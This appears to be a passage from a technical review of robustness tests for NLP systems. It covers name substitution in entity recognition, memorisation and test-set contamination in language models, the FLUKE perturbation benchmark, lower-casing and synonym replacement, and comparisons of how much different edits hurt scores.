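The way they chose the names weakens that conclusion. They first gave the recognisers each candidate name on its own and kept only the names that the recognisers got wrong. The 29-point loss for RoBERTa-CRF therefore comes from names picked to be hard, and gives little indication of how often the system would fail on an ordinary new name. *What do we Really Know about State of the Art NER?* replaced people's names without such a filter, and scores mostly fell by three points or less.

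If RoBERTa-CRF failed on the filtered names alone but reached an F1 of 63.4 when they appeared in sentences, the sentences must have helped it a great deal. It is hard to tell how much, because the people's names came from a different procedure and may not have passed through the filter.

Extra training helped a little. The best of three methods, which replaced the letters of names in the training data with random ones, raised RoBERTa-CRF's score on the new names from 63.4 to 66.3. A system can't memorize such names, so this training encourages it to learn from the surrounding words.

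### What have language models memorised?

Large language models have seen far more names than these recognisers have, and may have seen the test sets too. Zhan and colleagues, whose comparison of output formats appeared earlier, also tested whether their eight models recognise names or merely repeat pairings of names and labels from their training data. They kept the names but replaced the label words with arbitrary letters: A for organisations, B for people, C for locations and D for miscellaneous names. The correct output for "Paris" became `<C>Paris</C>`, for example. They then trained the models on the relabelled sentences.

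The scores hardly changed. On CoNLL-2003, average F1 fell by 0.17 points when the instructions explained the letters and rose by 0.01 when they didn't. On CleanCoNLL, a version with corrected annotations, it fell by 0.04 and rose by 0.02, respectively. Zhan and colleagues concluded that the models do not rely on memorised pairings.

The experiment does rule out a narrow kind of memorisation, because a model that could only output "LOC" after "Paris" would have failed. But a model that had memorised that Paris is a city could still use that fact. It would only have to learn that cities now take the letter C, and it had about 14,000 training sentences to learn that from. A model that had memorised every name in the test set and a model that used only the surrounding sentence could both pass, so only changing the names would tell them apart.

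Their error analysis suggests that knowledge of names matters. The trained Llama model found "Marcello Cuttitta", which an older recogniser missed, and they attribute this to the model's extensive knowledge of the world. The same knowledge probably caused its error on "Permian cash prices", where it labelled "Permian" as a location although the annotation rules call for "miscellaneous".

In a second test, Zhan and colleagues gave the models five examples in the prompt instead of training them. The scores were far below those of the trained models, so the models probably couldn't recite the annotated test set. This test doesn't show how they would do on unfamiliar names. CleanCoNLL doesn't show this either, because it corrects the labels but keeps the original news articles.

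Replacing the names comes closer to exposing memorised text, as Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found for translation in *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*. They studied Bloomz, whose training data included the translation test set FLORES-200, and used a Llama model with no reported exposure to it as a control. They measured BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the wording of a translation matches a reference. Bloomz scored suspiciously high on FLORES when translating into Malayalam, Odia and Tamil, but close to zero on two other datasets when translating from English into the same languages.

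Bloomz often reproduced the memorised translation even when the researchers gave it a badly distorted source sentence. They noticed that the names had survived the distortion, and suspected that names triggered the memory. To test this, they had another language model invent new names and put them into the source sentences. Replacing one name per sentence lowered Bloomz's BLEU by 5 to 10 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 10 to 20. Llama's score fell by about 5 and 10 points, respectively.

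Llama's drop in score suggests a problem with the measure. Tan and colleagues scored the outputs against the original reference translations, which still contain the old names, so a model lost credit for translating a new name correctly. This is the translation counterpart of scoring with unadjusted labels. Only the part of Bloomz's drop that exceeds Llama's points to memorisation, and even that is uncertain, because Bloomz started with much higher scores and so could fall further. Counting how often the old name appears in the output would be a more direct check, because a model can't have got that name from the altered source sentence.

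Another approach is to hide a name and have the model fill the gap. In *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026), models did this more accurately for texts from their training data than for other texts. The difference was small for older models and reached about 10% for newer ones. This test detects memory of a particular text and doesn't measure how well the model handles new names.

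Memorisation can also help without supplying the answer. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, took 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous topics, wrote 12 questions about each, and made ten versions in which invented names, numbers and dates replaced the real ones. Either the text contained the answer, or the right response was that it didn't. All nine models did worse on the invented versions. The accuracy of the strongest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 95.67% to 92.30%, which is a 78% increase in its error rate.

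Only 1.0% to 3.2% of the models' errors on reasoning questions about the invented versions were the real-world answers. If the models had simply been recalling facts, this share should have been much higher. Familiar material seems to make a text easier to reason about, even when the model doesn't copy an answer from memory. Because numbers and dates changed along with the names, the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss came from the names alone.

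### Other reasons for a drop

A new name usually differs from the old one in more than familiarity, most simply in length. If a recogniser tags each word of a name correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets a two-word name fully right 90% of the time and a seven-word name only 70% of the time. A swap that makes names longer therefore lowers entity-level F1 even if every word is equally easy. To control for length, the tester can replace names only with names of the same number of words, or report scores separately for each length.

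Rare names also tend to split into more subwords, which makes it hard to tell whether rarity or the number of subwords causes the errors. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) offers some evidence from an experiment on how often language models could reproduce a name from their internal representation of it. The name's frequency in a large collection of training text mattered more than its number of subwords, although the two are correlated. Reproducing a name is a different task from recognising one, so a tester should still check both properties, for example by choosing pairs of names that have the same number of subwords but differ in frequency. Subword counts depend on the model, so a list that suits one model may not suit another.

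Whether to match names on frequency depends on the purpose of the test. If Muslim names are rarer in Danish training text, this is probably one reason why recognisers miss them, but the people are missing from the results whatever the reason. Matching the two groups on frequency would therefore remove part of the disparity the test was meant to measure. Matching is useful for explaining a gap between groups, while typical, unmatched names are better for estimating its size.

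Random names can also clash with the sentence. If a Vietnamese name replaces "Emmanuel Macron" in "French president Emmanuel Macron", the label is still correct, but the sentence is odd and a model may do worse for that reason. Agarwal and colleagues' results suggest that such clashes did little harm to the systems they tested. The systems scored higher with American, Russian, Indian and Mexican names than with the originals, although those names were just as out of place in many of the sentences. Replacing names with familiar ones that clash equally is a good control because it shows how much of the loss comes from the clash.

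The clash can be worse for organisations, because "We withdrew money from the Bank of America" makes no sense if a newspaper replaces the bank. Agarwal and colleagues therefore sorted the organisations by hand into kinds such as banks, newspapers and sports teams, and swapped names only within a kind. They left bodies such as the United Nations unchanged. They also kept replacements consistent within each document, so that repeated mentions of a person still referred to the same person. Their program treated the first word of a name as the first name, which they admit is a Western assumption. A program that swaps in women's names also has to check the pronouns, or the text may refer to "Anne Østergaard" as "he".

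Clashes may matter more for language models, which have more knowledge of the world. When Tighidet and colleagues replaced a growing share of the names and numbers in a document, accuracy fell until about half were new, then partly recovered as the rest were replaced. They attribute the dip to conflict between the text and the model's prior knowledge about the names that are still real. A tester who wants to measure the effect of familiarity alone should therefore replace all of the names and numbers or none of them. The researchers wrote rules to keep each document coherent, for instance so that the dead and injured still added up to the total, and spent about two hours of human work per document.

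A name list may also contain ambiguous names, such as "Jordan", or names of the wrong type. The word-based network in Agarwal and colleagues' study scored only 37.8 with "Trinity Washington", because "Washington" is also the name of a city and a state. Putting such names in a separate set, as Agarwal and colleagues did with the difficult American names, keeps them from distorting the main result.

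Choosing names that systems get wrong makes this problem worse. Suppose 20 names on a list of 1,000 have the wrong type, and a recogniser fails on 10% of the other 980. It will probably label the 20 correctly, but its answers will count as errors, so a filter like *RockNER*'s would keep those names along with 98 genuine failures. The share of wrongly typed names would rise from 2% to 17%. Lin and colleagues removed wrongly linked names by hand, which reduces the risk. Having people relabel a sample without seeing the existing labels would catch some of the rest.

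## How do synonyms, rewording and capital letters compare?

Results for different kinds of edit are hard to compare when they come from different texts, models and scores. Otmakhova and colleagues designed *FLUKE* to test many kinds under the same conditions. It has 17 kinds of edit, from a wrong letter to a rewrite in Singaporean English, with about 100 altered texts per kind in each task. Most edits change only one thing in a text.

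The version that Otmakhova and colleagues published in March 2026 covers eight models. They trained three small ones (BERT, GPT-2 and T5) further for each task. The other five are large language models that received only instructions: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, and the reasoning models GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1. The entity recognition texts are Wikipedia sentences from the Few-NERD dataset.

The table gives the unrobustness score U, averaged over the eight models, for seven of the changes. In the pronoun task, a model decides which of two people or things a pronoun refers to. In the dialogue task, it decides whether the last turn contradicts what came before.

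| Change | Example | Entities | Pronouns | Dialogue | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place-specific names and things | "Anna" to "Dongxin" | 25.8 | 8.2 | 12.4 | 6.0 |
| Capital letters | "Battlefield 3" to "battlefield 3" | 11.5 | 7.6 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Punctuation and joined words | "little movie" to "littlemovie" | 7.8 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Active to passive voice | "Billy beat Tommy" to "Tommy was beaten by Billy" | 7.7 | 26.2 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
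| Negation | "were afraid" to "were not afraid" | 7.4 | 24.4 | 30.0 | 19.1 |
| Synonyms and related words | "organization" to "association" | 6.5 | 9.2 | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| Spelling | "fantastic" to "fantstic" | 5.0 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 2.1 |

Small differences between these figures mean little because the 95% intervals are wide. For example, GPT-5's U for synonyms in entity recognition is 8.5, with an interval from 4.1 to 13.7.

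The place-specific change had by far the largest effect on entity recognition. GPT-4o replaced names with ones from regions that are probably rare in training text, such as Central Asia and Oceania, and did the same with ordinary nouns, so "The bat hit the ball" became "The lakau hit the polo". Many of the resulting changes were improvements, so the U of 25.8 doesn't by itself show a serious weakness. An earlier version of the study reported the net change in F1 for six of the models, slightly adjusted for their starting scores. BERT gained 7.3 points and GPT-4o 4.4, while T5, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 gained between 0.7 and 1.5, and Claude 3.5 lost 4.1.

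Some of the change in scores may come from the labels. New names need new gold labels, and the crowd workers who supplied them often disagreed. The original labels came from other annotators, so a model's score on a sentence could change because the two groups marked the boundaries of a name differently.

### Each task depends on different cues

In "Rice beat Texas, even though they were the best team", "they" refers to Texas. If "beat" becomes "did not beat", "they" refers to Rice. Adding a negation changed the correct answer in 49% of the pronoun sentences, so a model has to work out the meaning of the whole sentence again. The correct labels for a named-entity recogniser stay the same, because both versions contain the same two names of the same type.

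Putting a sentence in the passive voice keeps its meaning but reverses the order of the names. BERT's U for this change was 35.8 in the pronoun task, although its net loss was under two points in the earlier version of the study. If the two versions used similar sentences, the gains and losses must have nearly cancelled out. This would happen if BERT tended to pick the first name, for example, because reversing the order would then make some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. GPT-5 had the lowest U for this change, 9.5.

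An entity recogniser relies more on the form of a name and the words next to it, so capital letters matter more for entities than for the other tasks, and unfamiliar words near a name can also cause errors. In sentences rewritten in Singaporean English, models labelled the particle "lah" as an organisation and the phrase "say a bit only" as a work of art.

### Are newer models less robust?

Averaged over all 17 changes, U for entity recognition was 6.4 for Llama 3.1, 7.4 for BERT, 9.3 for GPT-5 and 13.0 for DeepSeek R1. Part of the U for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 is probably noise between runs, because both ran at a temperature of 1. Their lowest U for any single change was 6.3 and 8.2 respectively, compared with 1.0 for Llama 3.1. The two reasoning models may therefore not be more fragile than the others, despite their higher averages.

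The researchers also told GPT-5, in one line at the start of the prompt, what kind of change had been made to the text. Its U for entities fell by 1.9 on average, but the average fall over six tasks was 0.2, which could easily be chance.

Increasing model size helped up to a point. On mathematical problems, U was 10.8 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, 4.2 with 70 billion, and 5.5 with 405 billion.

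### Capital letters

English writers capitalise names, so a recogniser can learn to treat a capital letter as evidence of a name. Otmakhova and colleagues found that models marked "animals" as a name when it became "ANIMALS" and missed "Amrinder" when it lost its capital. The models trained for the task depended on capitals most. In the earlier version of the study, changing the capitalisation lowered F1 by 16.9 points for GPT-2, 12.3 for BERT and 10.7 for T5, but by only 6.4 for Llama 3.1, 3.8 for Claude 3.5 and 0.5 for GPT-4o.

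BERT's U for capital letters is only 0.9 in the later version, which is puzzling because its F1 could not have fallen by 12 points if its answers had barely changed. The figures for GPT-2 and T5 agree across the two versions, so the BERT model probably changed. BERT has a cased form, which distinguishes "Apple" from "apple", and an uncased form, which first converts all text to lower case. An uncased model would receive the same input before and after the edit, so its U would be close to zero.

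The evidence for this explanation is mixed. BERT's U for capital letters was exactly 0 in both the dialogue and sentiment tasks, as expected from an uncased model. But the settings list the cased form, and BERT's U in the pronoun task was 15.2. In any case, BERT's average of 0.9 isn't good evidence that cased BERT copes well with changes in capitals. Leaving BERT out raises the average from 11.5 across all eight models to 12.9 across the other seven.

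*FLUKE* usually changes the capitals in one place per text. The tutorial from the Centre for Humanities Computing converts the whole Danish test set to lower case, with these results:

| System | Text | Entity precision | Entity recall | Entity F1 | Part-of-speech accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| spaCy small | original | 68.6 | 60.6 | 64.3 | 94.8 |
| spaCy small | lower case | 69.6 | 28.7 | 40.6 | 92.3 |
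| DaCy small | original | 82.9 | 82.3 | 82.6 | 97.8 |
| DaCy small | lower case | 60.7 | 21.3 | 31.6 | 93.4 |

In the tutorial's printed results, which this report uses, DaCy small lost 51 points of F1 and spaCy small lost 24. The tutorial's commentary instead describes DaCy small as slightly more robust, and it gives a different fall in recall for spaCy small, from 0.66 to 0.38.

Tagging suffered much less, probably because Danish capitalises few words apart from names and the first word of a sentence, so most tokens were already in lower case. Recognition of "miscellaneous" names also suffered less than recognition of other names, possibly because Danish writes adjectives of nationality, such as "dansk" (Danish), in lower case.

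Lower-casing is a convenient perturbation because it leaves token labels and character offsets unchanged, and readers can usually still find the names. Occasionally it removes a capital letter they need to recognize a name, as when "Brown" becomes "brown".

One way to make a recogniser less dependent on capitals is to train it on both the original sentences and lower-cased copies. Another is to predict where the capitals should be. Mayhew, Nitish and Roth (2020), in *Robust Named Entity Recognition with Truecasing Pretraining*, used unlabelled text to train a program to predict capitals, then passed its predictions to a recogniser. This improved results on text without capitals, even when the recogniser already used uncased BERT.

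A third way is to ignore capitals altogether, since a model gains little from them when writers use them inconsistently. Paik and Wense (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Uncased Tokeniziaion for Clinical Notes*, found that uncased models did better than cased ones on clinical notes, even at entity recognition.

Capitals appear to matter much less for recognising what a user wants. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on 500 requests from the MASSIVE dataset. Among the 28 models with reasonable accuracy, lower-casing did not measurably reduce accuracy, swapping neighbouring words reduced it by 2.2 points on average, and typing errors reduced it most. But most English requests in MASSIVE are already in lower case, so lower-casing them changes very little. The results on typing errors are more informative. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the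 highest accuracy on clean text (71.8%), but typing errors made it lose nearly nine times as many points as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers made only one set of random errors, so that ratio could change with another set.

### Ways of choosing a synonym

A program can find a replacement word in several ways, and each tends to produce its own kind of mistake. Augmenty offers three of these methods, according to its token reference page.

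The simplest source of synonyms is a dictionary written by the tester, which can list different replacements for each part of speech. For "act", the library's example gives "perform" and "move" for the verb and "action" and "deed" for the noun. The tester controls the quality of the replacements, but the test covers only the listed words. The level is easy to misread because it is the probability of replacing a word that is in the dictionary. If the dictionary covers a fifth of the words in a text, a level of 10% changes only 2% of the text's words on average.

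WordNet covers far more words and needs no preparation. By default, the library looks for synonyms with the same part of speech, so it does not replace the noun "act" with a verb. It can still choose a synonym for a different sense of the noun than the writer meant, and most of the replacements that Chiang and Lee examined had the wrong sense.

The third method uses word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. A program learns them from large amounts of text, giving similar vectors to words that occur in similar surroundings. By default, Augmenty picks a replacement at random from the ten words with the most similar vectors. Opposites often occur in similar surroundings, so "hot" may become "cold". This would ruin a sentiment test but is harmless for a tagger, since both words are adjectives. Changing "visited" to "visits" is more likely to affect a tagger test, because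 it changes the verb's form.

A program can also hide a word and have a language model such as BERT fill the gap. The new word usually fits the sentence, but it may have a different meaning or part of speech. For example, "terrible" fits "The food was ..." as well as "tasty" does.

Otmakhova and colleagues instead instructed GPT-4o to replace a word, with the original in its input. This can still change the meaning. One of their synonym examples replaces "suspect" with "doubt", but "I suspect he left" and "I doubt he left" mean nearly opposite things. Their category also includes broader and narrower terms, invented words and idioms, so the U of 6.5 does not measure the effect of synonyms alone.

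Poor synonyms can make a system look less robust than it is. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) used the language model Qwen 2.5-72B to grade students' short answers to science questions. Replacing words with synonyms reduced agreement with human grades more than any other edit. Typing errors, scanning errors and added filler words reduced it less, and paraphrasing had almost no effect. The researchers examined two answers that the model had wrongly rejected and found that the synonyms had changed the meaning or broken the grammar. A strict teacher might have rejected those answers too, so part of the drop in agreement probably comes from the poor synonyms rather than the model.

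### Raising the dose

Edits that change more of the text tend to hurt performance more, so testing only one strength of edit can mislead. Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026) tested several strengths in *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*. Their classifier assigns medical articles to types such as "randomised controlled trial" and "case report". These labels describe how researchers did a study, so they should stay the same if the article is about another disease.

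A program found the diseases, drugs, places and similar terms in 33,205 test articles and replaced 30%, 50% or 100% of those terms. One version of the test used synonyms, such as "large intestine cancer" for "colorectal cancer". The other used different concepts of the same kind, such as "Malignant neoplasm of dome of urinary bladder stage IV".

F1 fell further as the program replaced more terms, and it fell more when the replacements were different concepts rather than synonyms. Ming and colleagues also trained three classifiers to be more robust. When the program replaced 30% of the terms with synonyms, these did about as well as the original classifier. At 50% and 100%, two of the three clearly lost less F1 than the original, so testing only the mildest setting would have missed the benefit of the extra training.

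In the harshest test, the program replaced every term with a different concept and deleted, inserted and swapped words at random. The original classifier's F1 fell from 0.668 to 0.573. It missed 25.4% of the correct labels it had found before the edits. That loss alone would have lowered its recall from 0.658 to 0.491, but recall fell only to 0.513, so the classifier also found some correct labels it had missed before.

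The researchers assume that the labels remain correct, but random deletion could remove a word that the correct label depends on, such as "randomised". Some of the drop in performance may therefore be unavoidable, though the more robust classifiers avoided much of it. For randomised trials in humans, the original classifier's F1 fell by 0.192.

Replacing the medical terms with general markers in half of a classifier's training articles reduced its F1 loss on the same altered texts to 0.101, so nearly half of the original loss was avoidable. F1 on unaltered articles stayed at 0.668.

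### Does fluent rewording hurt more than damaged text?

According to the project page for FLUKE, models are more brittle to fluent changes, such as a new sentence structure, style or dialect, than to corruption such as flipped letters. To check this, the table shows the average U for each of two groups of changes. The first group is spelling, capital letters and punctuation. The second is passive voice, swapped roles, an added "and" phrase, casual style and Singaporean English. The researchers did not use swapped roles for mathematics or instruction-following, and they tested only the five large language models on those two tasks.

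| Task | Corruption | Fluent rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 5.2 | 17.3 |
| Dialogue | 3.7 | 8.5 |
| Sentiment | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| Mathematics | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Following instructions | 8.0 | 10.6 |
| Entities | 8.1 | 8.7 |

The claim holds for the first five tasks but not clearly for entities, as Otmakhova and colleagues acknowledge. Even the small gap for entities is doubtful, because swapping roles and adding phrases nearly always changed the gold names, so those texts needed new labels. If these two changes are left out, the average for fluent rewording is 8.3. The figures for casual style are also suspect. For BERT, GPT-2 and T5, they are identical to the figures for making a sentence shorter or longer, including the confidence intervals, so one set was probably copied from the other.

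The two groups also differ in how much text they change. A spelling edit in *FLUKE* changes a letter or two, while a rewrite in Singaporean English can change most of a sentence. Slight damage therefore did less harm than extensive rewording in this comparison, but heavier damage could do more harm than rewording. The Danish recognisers lost 13 to 38 points when typing errors affected many words.

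The task also affects which kind of rewording does more harm. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) tested a program that detects AI-written text. Its accuracy fell gradually as the researchers replaced more words with WordNet synonyms, and more sharply when they paraphrased whole sentences. Deng and colleagues found the reverse for grading. This is probably because a good paraphrase keeps the content that a grader relies on but removes the typical phrasing that a detector relies on.

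Results on personal information, such as names and addresses, suggest that damaged text is still the harder case for older entity recognisers. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared spaCy, Presidio (a tool that relies partly on fixed patterns) and the language model Qwen. The table gives their F1 scores on three kinds of difficult text.

| Text | spaCy | Presidio | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 0.522 | 0.659 | 0.869 |
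| Mixed languages | 0.660 | 0.731 | 0.817 |
| Run-on text without punctuation | 0.683 | 0.786 | 0.873 |

On informal, conversational text, spaCy scored 0.770 and Presidio 0.769, far above their scores on text with typing errors. Qwen handled typing errors almost as well as run-on text, perhaps because its training data included many misspellings. The scores come from different texts, so some of the gaps may reflect how hard the texts were to begin with.
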